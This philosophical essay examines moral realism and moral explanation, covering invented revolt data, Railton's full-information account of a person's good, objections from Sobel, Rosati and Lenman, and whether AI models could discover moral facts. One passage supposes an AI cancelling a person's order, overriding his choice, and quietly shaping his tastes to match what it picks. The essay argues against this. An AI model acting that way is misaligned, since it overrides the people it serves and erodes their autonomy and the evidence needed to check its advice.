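A model that contains the details starts with a 5% risk of revolt and adds 15 percentage points each for discriminatory courts, seized land and forced labour. The researchers then add a variable called "unjust", which is 1 for any regime with one of these practices and 0 for the rest. The forecasts do not improve, because anyone who knows the three details can already work out the fourth variable. The researchers also can't tell how much risk to assign to it. They could give "unjust" all 15 points and the details none, or give it 10 and each detail 5, and every forecast would stay the same. In this model the critics are right that the moral variable is redundant.

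Suppose the researchers instead throw out the details and keep "unjust". The model now predicts a 5% risk, plus 15 points if the regime is unjust. It fits the 400 regimes as well as the other model while using two numbers instead of four, and it replaces three separate facts with one pattern. This depends on the three rates being similar. If they had been 8%, 20% and 35%, the simpler model would have forecast 21% for all three and done much worse.

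The two models give different forecasts for new practices. Suppose the researchers find 100 regimes that take children away from the families of one ethnic group. The detailed model has no entry for this practice, so it forecasts 5 revolts. The simple model forecasts 20. If 19 occur, then "unjust" has captured a pattern that the detailed model missed. But the researchers must have classified the practice as unjust before they counted the revolts, or they would just be using "unjust" to mean "likely to revolt".

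Other general variables might explain the revolts as well as injustice does. Perhaps all four practices cause hardship, and hardship causes revolts. To check, the researchers could compare 200 regimes with equally severe food shortages, half of which ration food equally while the other half starve one region to feed the rest. If each half has 20 revolts, hardship explains them and "unjust" is unnecessary. If there are 6 revolts under equal rationing and 20 under the unequal policy, hardship is not the whole explanation. Even then, a critic could suggest replacing "unjust" with "unequal treatment". A naturalist need not object, since this might be a discovery about what injustice consists of.

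Resentment is a different sort of rival explanation, because injustice may cause it. Suppose that surveys of how much people resent their government predict revolts so well that knowing whether the government is unjust does not improve the prediction. Injustice could still contribute to revolts by causing the resentment. Similarly, once we know exactly what the trail in Harman's example looked like, learning that a proton made it does not help us predict what the physicist will think, even though the proton caused his thought.

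### If an AI's best models kept the variable

An AI that modelled thousands of societies might, without being asked to, develop a variable that was high for almost every regime people call unjust. The variable would have no label, but researchers might notice the pattern. This would be evidence that these regimes share something besides our disapproval, and that it affects what happens to them. It would also be harder to maintain that moral categories are useless in explanations. If a regime we had thought fair scored as high as the ones with forced labour, we would have good reason to look again at how it treats people, and might find that we had been wrong.

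But the variable would not be a reliable guide to injustice. If the AI had learned it only by predicting revolts, the variable would probably be low for a tyranny with an efficient secret police. We would still call the tyranny unjust, but we would be relying on our own moral judgment. The AI could avoid some of these errors by also predicting emigration, spending on guards and distrust of the courts, but somebody would still have to recognise them as errors.

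The variable would not prove that moral realism is true, either. Liggins suggests an equally general rival explanation, that the revolt happened because the society had an "alleged realizer of injustice", meaning some natural feature or other that would make it unjust if realists were right. In the invented data, a variable for having such a feature would be 1 for the same regimes as "unjust", so no number of revolts could favour one explanation over the other. Realists object that we could get rid of any higher-level fact this way. Liggins answers that he is only supplying a rival explanation, and that we have to judge each such rival on its merits. A Cornell realist might not find this one very threatening, because on her view having such a feature is very close to being unjust.

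Sinclair raises a similar doubt about language. He accepts that moral explanations can be good, and that we might lose information if we gave them up. But the word "unjust" could be useful in an explanation without naming a property. Perhaps people use it to express disapproval of many different arrangements, and these arrangements tend to provoke revolts.

How much the AI knows matters too. Some explanations are good only for people who know very little, such as the saying that a red sky at night means fine weather. An AI with limited data might keep "unjust" as a convenient summary, while one that could follow every law and household might drop it. The second AI might also drop "temperature", so its dropping "unjust" would not show that injustice is unreal. Sinclair suggests a more modest principle: a good explanation gives the people who depend on it some reason to believe in the things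 it cites, though that reason could disappear once they knew more.

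## Railton's account: what a fully informed adviser would want

Unlike the Cornell realists, Peter Railton tries to define moral words in non-moral ones. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he defines what is good for a person by what that person would want if fully informed, and then defines moral rightness by what is good for everyone affected. He offers these definitions as reforms of our ordinary notions, and expects us to judge them partly by whether they help explain what people do. If the definitions are good, an AI would have a fairly clear idea of what to look for.

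### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He craves milk because it is familiar and he wants to settle his stomach. But he is dehydrated, which travellers often fail to notice, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Plenty of clear fluids would soon help him and even ease his homesickness.

Railton calls Lonnie's wants, conscious or not, his subjective interests. They are a poor guide to what is good for him, since he wouldn't want the milk if he knew what it would do. So Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings, and no tendency to choose bad means to his ends. We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want to want if he were in Lonnie's position, and he chooses clear fluids. We don't ask what he wants for himself, because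 his needs differ from Lonnie's. Lonnie might badly need a guidebook, for example, which would be no use to Lonnie-Plus.

Lonnie therefore has an objective interest in clear fluids. Railton uses "objective interest" to mean the facts that would lead Lonnie-Plus to give this advice, such as the state of Lonnie's body, his tastes, his ability to acquire new ones and the drinks he can get. Something is good for a person if it satisfies one of his objective interests. Roughly, a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing". Railton's "Facts and Values", also from 1986, contains a similar definition, which Loeb (1995) quotes. Philosophers call Railton's view a full-information account, meaning that it defines a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would want for the actual, less informed one.

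Clear fluids are good for Lonnie only as a means to something else. Railton calls a thing intrinsically good for someone if it is in that person's interest without reference to any other interest, and he does not assume that the same things are intrinsically good for everyone. He allows that some people might need cruel or repulsive things to flourish, and he would call those things good for them but morally bad. So an AI that gave Lonnie perfect advice about his own good would not yet be giving him moral advice.

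### How wants drift towards interests

Railton needs objective interests to explain something, or they would be only a definition. He compares Lonnie with Tad, who is in the same condition but happens to want clear fluids and drinks them. Tad feels better and Lonnie doesn't, because Tad's wants matched his interests better. Their beliefs don't explain the difference, since Lonnie could be sure that milk was good for him and still feel worse after drinking it.

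Interests can also change wants. Suppose Lonnie drinks the milk and feels terrible. He then sees a sign for 7-Up, buys several bottles because the taste reminds him of home, and feels much better the next morning. When he falls ill on later trips, he looks for 7-Up again or settles for a local lime soda. Eventually he wants clear drinks whenever he feels like this, and can't face milk. His wants have moved closer to his interests, although he may never have heard of dehydration. Railton thinks the same process works for larger choices. For example, a student who expected to become a mathematician might take courses in both mathematics and philosophy and find that philosophy suits him better.

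Railton's main argument for this mechanism is that creatures whose wants had nothing to do with their needs would have died out. He admits the argument has only a "breezy plausibility". He also says the mechanism is unreliable. People can go their whole lives without noticing some of their most important interests, and a culture can teach them to want things that harm them. He mentions that people eat more and more sugar even in societies that know it is bad for them.

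Railton's theory predicts that people will understand their own interests better as they gain experience, and that they will agree most about what is desirable where trial and error works well. He doesn't claim to have tested these predictions. An AI with long records of people's working lives could check whether those who have tried several jobs end up in ones that suit them better. If they didn't, even when they were free to choose and could easily tell how each job was going, this would count against the theory.

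### Whether advice makes something good

Railton holds that Lonnie-Plus recommends water because it is good for Lonnie, and that the recommendation isn't what makes it good. Similarly, if a perfectly informed physicist put the chance of some radioactive decay at one in five, she would do so because the laws of physics make it one in five.

David Enoch gives a reason to prefer this order of explanation in a 2005 paper, which a commenter on gwern's *Against utilitarianism* quotes. We check the batteries in a watch because we want its reading to match the time. If the reading determined the time, checking would be pointless, since whatever the watch showed would be right. Similarly, it makes sense to ask for a well-informed adviser if the adviser is tracking something that was already there.

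But Railton then has to explain why Lonnie's dehydration is relevant to his good and his shoe size is not. If the dehydration is relevant only because it would move Lonnie-Plus, then Lonnie-Plus's wants still determine which facts count. If it is relevant for some other reason, perhaps because illness is bad for people whatever they want, then we need a separate theory of what is good for people, and Lonnie-Plus is just a convenient way to apply it.

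Railton suggests that we might eventually do without Lonnie-Plus. People's desires seem to change in regular ways as their beliefs change, and we could use a general theory of these changes, together with the facts about Lonnie, to work out what he would want if he were informed. An AI might be very good at building such a theory, but it would still be assuming that informed wants are the right thing to look for.

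### An AI as the adviser

An AI could not be Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, but it could estimate what he would say. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), an article by crazy88 and a co-author on the forum LessWrong, makes a related distinction. Philosophers who define a person's good by what an ideal adviser would want need the definition to give the right answer in every case. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, only has to be accurate enough, because it is a way of finding out what people value.

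A comment on the article describes how the prediction might work. The AI builds a model of how a person makes decisions, separates his values from his beliefs, replaces his beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and sees what choice the model then predicts. If a man reaches for a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water, the corrected model would predict that he chooses water. The commenter concedes that human decisions are messy and that this would be far from easy. Lonnie, like the man with the bleach, is a simple case because he already wants to feel better and is wrong only about how. If he were wondering whether to have children, new information might change his values as well as his beliefs.

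Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that an observer could predict what someone's informed self would want for its own sake. In his example, David is miserable in a foreign country and about to turn on some boring radio news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose that listening to music is intrinsically good for him. Zhuang considers three possibilities:

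- We can't know what informed David would want. Then his good seems to rest on personal desires that the account doesn't explain, and the account may be circular.
- We know because David already loves music. Then his good depends on his present state of mind, and we have said nothing about people who have never heard music but would love it.
- We know because David would love music once he was informed. Then it is unclear why the actual David, who may feel nothing when he hears it, has any reason to go.

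Railton has a fairly good answer to the last of these. Informed David is supposed to take account of the actual David's tastes and of whether he could acquire new ones, so he wouldn't want the actual David to go to a festival that would bore him. The first possibility isn't obviously circular either, because David could have an interest that nobody else knows about. But Zhuang is right that intrinsic interests are much harder to discover than the right drink for a dehydrated man. An AI could look at how people like David responded to their first concert, but it would probably learn more by asking David how he liked his.

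An AI could predict what Lonnie would want, or it could tell him that he is dehydrated and what milk would do, and let him choose. Railton expects people to judge their own interests better than third parties do, other things being equal. That condition fails when the third party knows far more medicine, but Lonnie still has evidence that the AI lacks unless he reports it, such as how he feels the next morning. Informing people also provides a modest test of the AI's predictions. Researchers could have an AI predict what a thousand patients will choose once they understand a treatment, then explain the treatment to them and compare their choices with the predictions. This would not show what the patients would want with full information, and, as Railton points out, even asking people about their preferences tends to affect their answers.

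An AI could also replace Lonnie's judgment by cancelling the milk and ordering water. Railton's definition doesn't justify this. Water can be good for Lonnie even if it is bad for him to have someone else decide what he drinks, and Lonnie-Plus might well want him to make his own mistakes, especially about work or marriage. The AI would also destroy some of its evidence. If it always chose for Lonnie, neither of them would learn from what he would have chosen. If it gradually shaped his tastes so that he liked whatever it picked, his satisfaction would no longer show that it had picked well.

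### A self too different to ask

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that the approach is unworkable. One of his objections is that Lonnie-Plus might be a bad judge of Lonnie's life. Having got used to perfect knowledge, he might see that life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that Lonnie would be better off dead. That is true of some lives, but Lonnie-Plus would be reacting to the contrast with his own, and Lonnie's life might be perfectly pleasant. Sobel also suggests that acquiring so much experience could drive Lonnie-Plus mad. We could stipulate that he stays sane, but perhaps anyone who could do so would be too unlike Lonnie to speak for him.

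In gwern's view, these worries treat an ideal judge too much like a human being. That is a good reply on behalf of an AI, which might predict Lonnie's wants without being horrified by his ignorance, but it helps Railton less, because he wants to know how Lonnie himself would respond, and Lonnie is human. Railton does ask Lonnie-Plus to imagine taking Lonnie's place, which should make him care how Lonnie's life goes. But Railton concedes that Lonnie-Plus may be unable to set his own desires aside. He considers this a problem for measuring interests, not a reason to doubt that they exist.

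Connie Rosati raises a related objection. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. If Lonnie-Plus came to care only about pure mathematics, it would be odd to tell Lonnie that his own good lay in mathematics unless he could come to care about it too.

We could try giving Lonnie-Plus less information. Murphy (1999) suggests that a more modest requirement might escape the objections of Sobel and Rosati. But then we have to say how much is enough, and Loeb shows why that is difficult. If we include only what the science of the day can establish, a person's good implausibly depends on when he lives. For example, breathing asbestos dust would not have been bad for a builder until scientists discovered that it causes disease.

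### Lives that nobody can compare

Rosati (1995) notes that full-information accounts appeal partly because they seem to provide a standard for comparing very different lives, even if we could never apply it ourselves. Sobel doubts that even a fully informed person could apply it. He thinks we can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life may make us unable to experience another without bias.

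Suppose Ana grew up in a remote religious community and is deciding whether to leave and become a war reporter. Her informed self needs to know what both lives are like. If she tries reporting first, she can't then experience the community as someone who never left it. Sobel thinks the best solution would be for her to live one life, forget it, live the other, and then remember both. But remembering a quiet, devout life after ten years of reporting wars may be very different from living it, and she may no longer be able to judge it fairly.

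In their article, crazy88 and a co-author suggest using a parliament instead, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of Ana who had developed in different ways, and have them vote and bargain over what she should do. None of them would need to lose her memory, but each might misjudge the others' lives because none would have lived them all. If most of Ana's possible lives would drive her mad, a randomly chosen parliament would have a mad majority. The simulations might also be people, in which case the AI's developers would have obligations to them. It is also hard to believe that Ana's good consists in the result of a vote, because a different voting rule could change that result. The vote is more plausible as a way to estimate her good.

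Perhaps the best reply is that some lives cannot be ranked exactly. Railton allows that several alternatives might be equally good for a person, and he leaves open how definite objective interests are. If Ana's two lives are like that, an AI that confidently told her which was better would be mistaken, however much it knew about her.

### Whether the adviser needs to have felt pain

Railton requires information to be vivid as well as complete, so Lonnie-Plus presumably knows what Lonnie's stomach cramps feel like. A system that had never felt anything might know all about the nerves involved without knowing how the cramps feel. Philosophers often compare such cases with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She seems to learn something new when she first sees red.

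Anton Tupa, whose 2006 thesis gwern discusses, has trouble seeing how knowing what an experience is like could be evaluative in any important sense. That seems too strong for pain, which is bad mostly because of how it feels. But an adviser may not need to have felt a pain to know how bad it is for someone. Surgeons who have never had a kidney stone know that patients beg for relief and accept risky operations to get it. An AI could learn this from the same patients. The surgeons have at least felt other pains, which may help them interpret what patients tell them. Researchers could test whether it does by comparing how well the AI, people who have had a kidney stone and people who haven't predict the choices of patients who have had one.

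The AI would be at more of a disadvantage with babies, or with people whose dementia stops them from describing what they feel. Carers fill this gap partly by imagining themselves in the patient's place. They may imagine wrongly, but an AI that had never felt pain could only extrapolate from behaviour, bodily signs and other people's reports. Comparing pain between people is also difficult, because two patients who both rate their pain at seven out of ten may not be suffering equally. Railton's account of morality depends on such comparisons, but even people who have felt pain can't make them directly, since nobody has felt both patients' pain.

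### From personal good to moral rightness

Railton uses the example of a collapsed roof to move from what is good to what ought to be done. We might explain the collapse by saying that the rafters ought to have been thicker for so much snow. This "ought" fits easily into a causal explanation because it describes what a roof needs to stay up. Railton thinks moral claims could help explain events in a similar way if we had a suitable standard for societies.

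Railton asks what makes an evaluation moral. Moral evaluation usually concerns more than one person's interests, and the strongest party's interests don't automatically win. So he takes the moral point of view to be impartial and equally concerned with everyone affected. On his account, an act or practice is right to the degree that it approaches what would be rational to approve, given full and vivid information, if everyone's objective interests counted equally. He calls this rationality from a social point of view, or social rationality.

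To compare two people's interests, we imagine being each person in turn and ask in which case it would matter more to us to have that person's interest satisfied. Railton assumes that fully informed people would mostly agree on the answers. He then adds up the interests and favours the largest total, but he doesn't assume that all interests reduce to a single good such as happiness.

Suppose a council is choosing between two flood barriers, and we can measure effects on people's interests in units. A high barrier would benefit 1,000 townspeople by 3 units each but flood the land of 100 villagers, who would lose 20 units each. A low barrier would benefit the townspeople by 1 unit each and harm the villagers by 1 unit each.

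| How the council counts interests | High barrier | Low barrier | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | +1,000 | +900 | High |
| Villagers at half weight | +2,000 | +950 | High |
| Everyone by the same rule, but losses count double | −1,000 | +800 | Low |

A perfectly informed AI could supply the units and do the sums, but it could not determine from them which row to use. Railton's standard is the top row, but the bottom row is also impartial, since it treats a townsperson's loss exactly like a villager's. Railton admits that his historical evidence is too coarse to distinguish his standard from close rivals, including ones that take account of how benefits are distributed.

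### When a society discounts some people's interests

That evidence concerns a social version of Lonnie's feedback. When a society gives too little weight to a group's interests, Railton expects discontent. The group and its allies then press for better treatment, and if they succeed, the society's rules move closer to social rationality. His examples include rebellions against feudalism and campaigns for the vote and for collective bargaining. People may become alienated and stop respecting authority while they still believe the society treats them fairly, so their beliefs about justice can't explain the discontent.

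Railton doesn't say this always happens, since people may have learned to want less than is good for them, or may be too scattered to organise or too frightened to protest. Plantation slavery in the Americas began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years, so he doesn't claim that societies always improve. He expects rules to come closest to social rationality where nearly everyone can harm others and benefits from restraint, as with rules against theft and violence. He expects slower progress on slavery, caste and the position of women, where some people have much more power than others.

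With so many qualifications, the theory could fit almost any history. To test it, researchers would have to measure in advance how easily each group could organise and how much repression it faced. They could then compare groups that were alike in these ways but whose interests received different weight. If the neglected groups were no more alienated or rebellious than the others, that would be evidence against Railton.

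Evidence that people rebel mainly when they lose something they are used to would also count against Railton's explanation of unrest. Railton notes that in the histories he relies on, long-suffering groups often act only when somebody threatens their customary rights. Privileged groups fight for theirs as well. If aristocrats losing unfair privileges were as likely to revolt as peasants losing fair ones, the breach of custom might explain unrest better than the neglect of people's interests does.

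Another problem is that the villagers would probably protest against the high flood barrier even if the council had counted their interests equally, because they would still lose their land. Protest shows that people are losing, but larger interests may have outweighed theirs without anyone discounting them. Railton could answer that a group whose interests count equally will usually win some of the time, so he would look for groups that lose repeatedly. This is a sensible test, but a small minority could keep losing even under an equal count.

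### Whether evidence supports counting everyone equally

Railton builds the equal counting of everyone's interests into his description of the moral point of view, before he looks at any history. The history gives it only limited support. He points to a long, uneven trend for moral rules to cover more people, from the tribe to the nation and then to humanity, but his mechanism works by pressure, and some groups can exert much more of it than others. He says the most one could expect is a trend towards including groups that can mobilise to some degree. Children and future generations can't mobilise, so he has to add that other people come to identify with them.

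Suppose an AI studied thousands of societies to find which weighting of people's interests best predicted political stability. It might find that a government was safest if it gave an army officer's interests five times the weight of a farm worker's. We would conclude that the AI had measured power, not that officers matter five times as much, and we would go on believing that everyone's interests count equally.

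Railton can defend this response, because he says that a definition of a moral word should express a recognisable notion of goodness or rightness as well as help explain events, and a standard that favoured army officers would not be recognisable as rightness. But that defence relies on our existing sense of what morality is. Someone who thinks that parents should give extra weight to their own children, or that animals' interests should count too, could appeal to the same sense, and measuring everybody's interests more accurately would not show who was right.

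## Moral intuitions as observations shaped by theory

Railton's case for counting everyone equally relies on our existing sense of what morality is, and moral philosophers rely on that sense constantly. They call the resulting judgments intuitions. These judgments come quickly and feel compelling, although we can't fully explain how we reached them. If intuitions are only products of upbringing, an inquiry that depends on them doesn't look much like science. Boyd answers that scientists also depend on trained intuitions, and that these help them find things out.

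### What training adds to seeing

Harman's physicist looks into a cloud chamber and sees a proton go by, while a visitor sees a thin white streak. Years in the laboratory have made the step from streak to proton automatic, so the physicist doesn't first notice a streak and then work out what made it. Philosophers call this a theory-laden observation, one that only somebody with suitable background beliefs or training can make.

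The physicist's report of a proton is worth more than the visitor's guess only if a proton caused the streak, the streak caused his judgment, and what he learned about which particles leave which tracks is roughly right. Training isn't enough. An astrologer may have trained for just as long and see a difficult month in a birth chart just as quickly, but her theory is false.

*Moral Experience* lists David McNaughton, John Greco and Terence Cuneo among the philosophers who think that we literally perceive moral properties. Boyd doesn't need so strong a claim. He says that observation plays the same part in moral reasoning as it does in science. By observation he means watching how people fare, which includes noticing our own feelings and recognising other people's through sympathy, sources that psychologists and historians also rely on.

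Boyd treats intuitions separately, as trained judgments. Physicists acquire a feel for their subject from theory and laboratory work, and they can rarely spell out everything that goes into it. Sometimes this feel reflects a deeper understanding than anyone has yet put into a theory. Boyd thinks moral intuitions are similar. A social worker might sense that something is wrong in a household before she can say what it is.

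Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, explains why Boyd needs observation as well. Suppose a chemistry professor, Lenman and a Stone Age hunter each have a hunch about a new chemical hypothesis. The professor's is worth far more than the other two because it comes from a body of chemistry that experiments have confirmed. But somebody eventually has to test the hypothesis. If people could check moral intuitions only against more moral intuitions, the comparison with chemistry would fail.

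### Reflective equilibrium as a method of discovery

John Rawls named the method of reflective equilibrium. When a judgment about a case conflicts with a principle, or with something else we know about the world, we revise whichever we have less reason to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* reports the objection that this method is morally conservative. It starts from what we already believe and makes those beliefs fit together, which seems more like organizing them than discovering anything.

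Boyd replies that scientists do the same thing. They use the theories they already accept to design experiments, decide which hypotheses are worth testing and interpret instrument readings. For example, a physicist who learns that a thermometer's glass expands slightly when heated can correct the thermometer's readings and use them to improve the theory of heat. In Boyd's view, this dependence on theory is what makes scientific methods reliable, provided the theories are roughly true.

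A medical case shows how moral reasoning might lead to a discovery in the same way. As late as the 1980s, some surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic. They thought anaesthetics were dangerous for babies, and many doubted that babies felt pain as adults do. They also believed, like everyone else, that it is wrong to cause a patient needless pain. These beliefs seemed consistent until researchers measured babies' stress hormones during surgery and found that babies who had proper pain relief reacted less severely and did better afterwards. Surgeons then had to change either their beliefs or their practice, and they stopped operating this way because they had discovered that it seriously wronged babies.

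But the measurements didn't force that choice. A surgeon could have made his beliefs consistent by deciding that pain doesn't matter if the patient won't remember it. Most of us would reject this as soon as we imagined having an operation fully awake and then taking a drug to forget it. That response is another intuition. Measuring hormones corrected a belief about what babies feel, but it couldn't confirm that pain matters even when it is forgotten.

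### Roughly true beginnings

On Boyd's account, reflective equilibrium leads towards the truth only if the beliefs people start with are already "relevantly approximately true", in science as much as in ethics. In the earlier example of the city whose citizens live off bonded labour, philosophers might start from the conviction that labourers are born to serve and adjust their principles until everything fitted. More data about harvests and working hours would make their system more coherent but no closer to the truth.

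The starting beliefs don't have to be close to the truth. Boyd's example is the seventeenth-century theory that matter consists of tiny particles, or corpuscles. It was wrong about almost everything, but right that the properties of stable particles determine the chemical properties of a substance, and that was enough to point chemists in a useful direction. Boyd also accepts that, on his view, most people have probably been badly wrong in thinking that morality rests on God's will. He doesn't think this ruined their other moral judgments. Before Darwin, nearly all biologists thought God had designed every species, and they still learned an enormous amount about anatomy.

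It is harder to say whether our starting beliefs were good enough. Boyd assumes for the sake of argument that goodness is his cluster of human goods. On that assumption, our starting beliefs were good enough if people have known enough about their own needs, at least since the ancient Greeks, to keep learning about them. He thinks they plainly have. He even thinks moral knowledge is easier to explain than knowledge of chemistry, because our ability to recognise our own needs didn't depend on luck, as the guess about particles did.

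This is convincing about needs, but unless Boyd is right about what goodness is, it doesn't show that our moral beliefs were roughly true. Someone who thinks morality is mostly about rights could agree that the Greeks understood hunger and loneliness very well, but still think they began far from the truth about slavery.

Lenman raises a related problem. Chemists can point to successes that people who don't share their theories would recognise. If Plato and Aristotle heard about aeroplanes and modern medicine, they would conclude that we must be right about something. But if they heard that slavery is now illegal almost everywhere and that democracy has spread, Aristotle might be unimpressed and Plato horrified. Lenman suspects that almost any change in moral outlook looks like progress to the people who have made it.

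I think Boyd in effect has a partial answer. Aristotle would not have to share our ethics to be impressed that most children now survive, so our knowledge of human needs has some success that people with other ethical views could recognise.

The belief that labourers have as strong a claim to freedom as their masters is not supported by any success of that kind. Lenman himself thinks people settle what goodness consists of by moral reflection, which evidence can inform but not decide. How to achieve goodness is then an empirical question.

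### Intuitions as the output of learning

Boyd doesn't say much about how people acquire moral intuitions. Some psychologists have described them as automatic, alarm-like emotional reactions. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, contrasts this picture with research suggesting that the emotional system learns flexibly. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he argues that people build general models of situations and of other people from experience. When we consider an action, we use these models to imagine what would happen, how it would feel and what sort of person would do it. This produces the intuition, and we can't easily see how we reached it.

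His evidence includes polls of his students about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless somebody intervenes in a way that kills one other person. He also asked whether they would trust a roommate less after learning that the roommate had intervened.

| Case | How the five survive | Students who would approve | Most common effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | You turn the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one worker | About 80% | No change |
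| Loop | You turn it onto a track that leads back to the five, but it hits a large worker and stops | About 80% | No change |
| Wave | You wave the five off the track, but another man follows your signal onto it and dies | 70–90% | No change |
| Footbridge | You push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path | 25–30% | Less trust |
| Beckon | You beckon a large man onto the track, and his body stops the trolley | About 35% | Less trust |

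The students generally objected to Beckon, where nobody touches the victim, so they weren't simply recoiling from physical violence. Nor were they objecting to using a man's body to stop the trolley, since they generally accepted Loop. Railton suggests that they are judging what kind of person would do such a thing. Other researchers have found that people who say they would push the man score higher, on average, on tests for psychopathy. Railton calls his classroom polls only suggestive, since they weren't controlled experiments.

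Even if he is right, the students may be good at judging something other than right and wrong. A roommate who would push a stranger off a bridge to save five lives may well be less trustworthy, but it doesn't follow that pushing the stranger would be wrong.

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* objects more generally that philosophers still need to give reasons to trust their moral intuitions, however sophisticated the learning behind them. A learner gets better at whatever the feedback rewards. A child in a slave-owning family might learn very accurately whom she is allowed to hit and whose crying the adults ignore, and her moral intuitions would be wrong because she had learned this so well.

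Railton can point out that children don't just absorb what adults teach them. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures question rules they think are harmful or unfair, even when the rules come from someone in authority. But he also notes that young children come to favour familiar people and, later, members of their own group. Learning seems to produce both tendencies, so we can't tell which to trust just from knowing that children learned them. Greene (2017), in what he calls a friendly counterpoint to Railton, says they agree about the strengths and limits of this kind of learning and differ mainly in emphasis.

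Hutton thinks people can form reliable moral beliefs even if their emotions are unreliable, as long as they notice the warning signs. Somebody might feel uneasy about her own anger, for example, or see that her friends are shocked by it. Watching for these signs is good advice in a reasonably decent community, but it would help the slave-owner's daughter much less, because her friends would be shocked if she showed sympathy.

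### What kind of evidence a model's verdict is

In 2020, before today's language models, Railton suggested that machines could learn ethics as children and apprentices do, by watching people and working with them, instead of following principles that programmers had written. He says he has no expertise in how machines might do this. Railton (2022), in *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*, asked whether the learning methods that had worked for games and translation might also work for recognising moral issues.

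Language models learn quite differently from children. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, including people's moral verdicts, arguments, court judgments and novels. Raters then compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Another model can do some of the rating by applying written principles, but it also learned from human text.

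A model's moral verdict might count as an observation. The model has only a description of the case, but that doesn't matter much, since a physicist can see a proton's track in somebody else's photograph. Learning from text isn't a problem in itself either, because the physicist learned most of what he knows about protons from books. The important difference is how they are corrected. A physicist who misreads tracks finds that his predictions fail, whereas training makes a model's bad moral answers more likely when raters like them.

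A model's moral verdict may be closer to secondhand testimony than to observation. An encyclopedia can pass on chemical knowledge without doing experiments, and a model could pass on moral knowledge in the same way if the people who wrote its training text had any. But that text mixes the writing of people who understood a question with that of people repeating what they had heard. We usually can't trace a verdict to a particular person and ask how they knew, and if the case is new, there may be no such person.

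Even if the verdict only summarises opinions, it can be more accurate than the individual opinions that went into it. If 101 raters judge a case independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if the raters all share a mistake, such as the belief that babies hardly feel pain, adding more raters only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

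Researchers could test whether a model does more than summarise its training texts by training one only on texts written before 1970. They would give it the later measurements of babies' stress hormones, without comment, and ask whether it is wrong to operate on babies without anaesthetic. In a second run, they would give it invented measurements that showed no distress. If the model condemned the practice only in the first run, its answer would depend on the evidence and not just on what doctors used to say. The model would have applied a principle the doctors already held to a fact they didn't have. That would be a moral discovery about surgery, but it wouldn't show that the model could correct a mistaken principle.

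Researchers could also change one detail of a case at a time. A model that responds to the moral facts should give the same verdict when they change a patient's name, and a different one when they add a note deep in her long record that she had refused the treatment. People often miss such details when they are tired or in a hurry. Still, someone has to decide beforehand which details ought to matter. The same problem applies to high scores on tests of moral judgment if the testers use human verdicts as the correct answers.

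### A nurse and a model judge the same case

Suppose a man of eighty with dementia had a hip operation two days ago. His doctor prescribed morphine, to be given if he asks for it. He hasn't asked, and has had none for thirty hours. When staff ask whether he is in pain, he says no or doesn't answer, and they record a pain score of zero. An experienced nurse comes on duty, helps turn him over, and immediately thinks it is wrong to leave him like this. A language model with access to the ward's records gives the same verdict.

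| | The nurse | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about this patient | He grimaces, holds his leg stiffly and hasn't touched his lunch | His pulse jumps whenever staff turn him, and the prescription depends on his asking |
| Background knowledge | She has seen many patients like him relax after a dose | It has learned from medical texts that people with dementia often can't report pain |
| What the other might miss | He is frightened as well as in pain | Patients with dementia on this ward get half as much morphine as others after the same operation |
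| What could mislead | The ward's habit of assuming that quiet patients are comfortable | Pain scores of zero that staff recorded without looking closely |

A visitor might see only a quiet old man, so the nurse's observation is theory-laden in much the same way as the physicist's. She can also test it. If the doctor agrees to a dose and the man then relaxes and starts to eat, she has good evidence that he was in pain. A developer could give the model similar feedback by training it on what happened to patients after each dose, as well as on what staff wrote about them.

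Neither kind of feedback shows that it was wrong to leave him in pain. The nurse learned that from her parents and colleagues, and perhaps from having been in pain herself, while the model learned it from what people like them have written. She learned it more directly, but she hasn't tested her belief against anything the model lacks, unless her own experience of pain counts as a test.

Now suppose the record also shows that a dose of morphine nearly stopped the man's breathing on the night after his operation. Then the doctor was right to be cautious, although he should have tried another kind of pain relief. A nurse who acted only on the grimace could do serious harm, and the model would have an advantage if it had taken in the whole record and she hadn't.

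The case is different if the man had been addicted to morphine when he was younger and, before he developed dementia, had asked never to have it again. The nurse and the model might both know this and still disagree about whether his earlier wishes outweigh his present pain. Neither more skill at recognising pain nor more records would settle that disagreement.

If a nurse and an AI model agree that a hospital patient is in pain, the hospital has some reason to be more confident that he is, because the nurse relied on his face and the model on his pulse. If they also agree that it is wrong to leave him in pain, that gives the hospital much less reason to be more confident in the moral judgment, since the model may have learned it partly from things nurses wrote.

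## What better models of welfare and society would settle

Better measurements ended the practice of operating on babies without anaesthetic, and an optimist about AI can say they would end most moral disputes too. People who argue about prisons or drug laws often want similar things for everyone involved but disagree about who gets hurt, how badly, and what would happen under a different policy. An AI that modelled human welfare and society much better than we do could settle those questions, and that might end a lot of moral disagreement.

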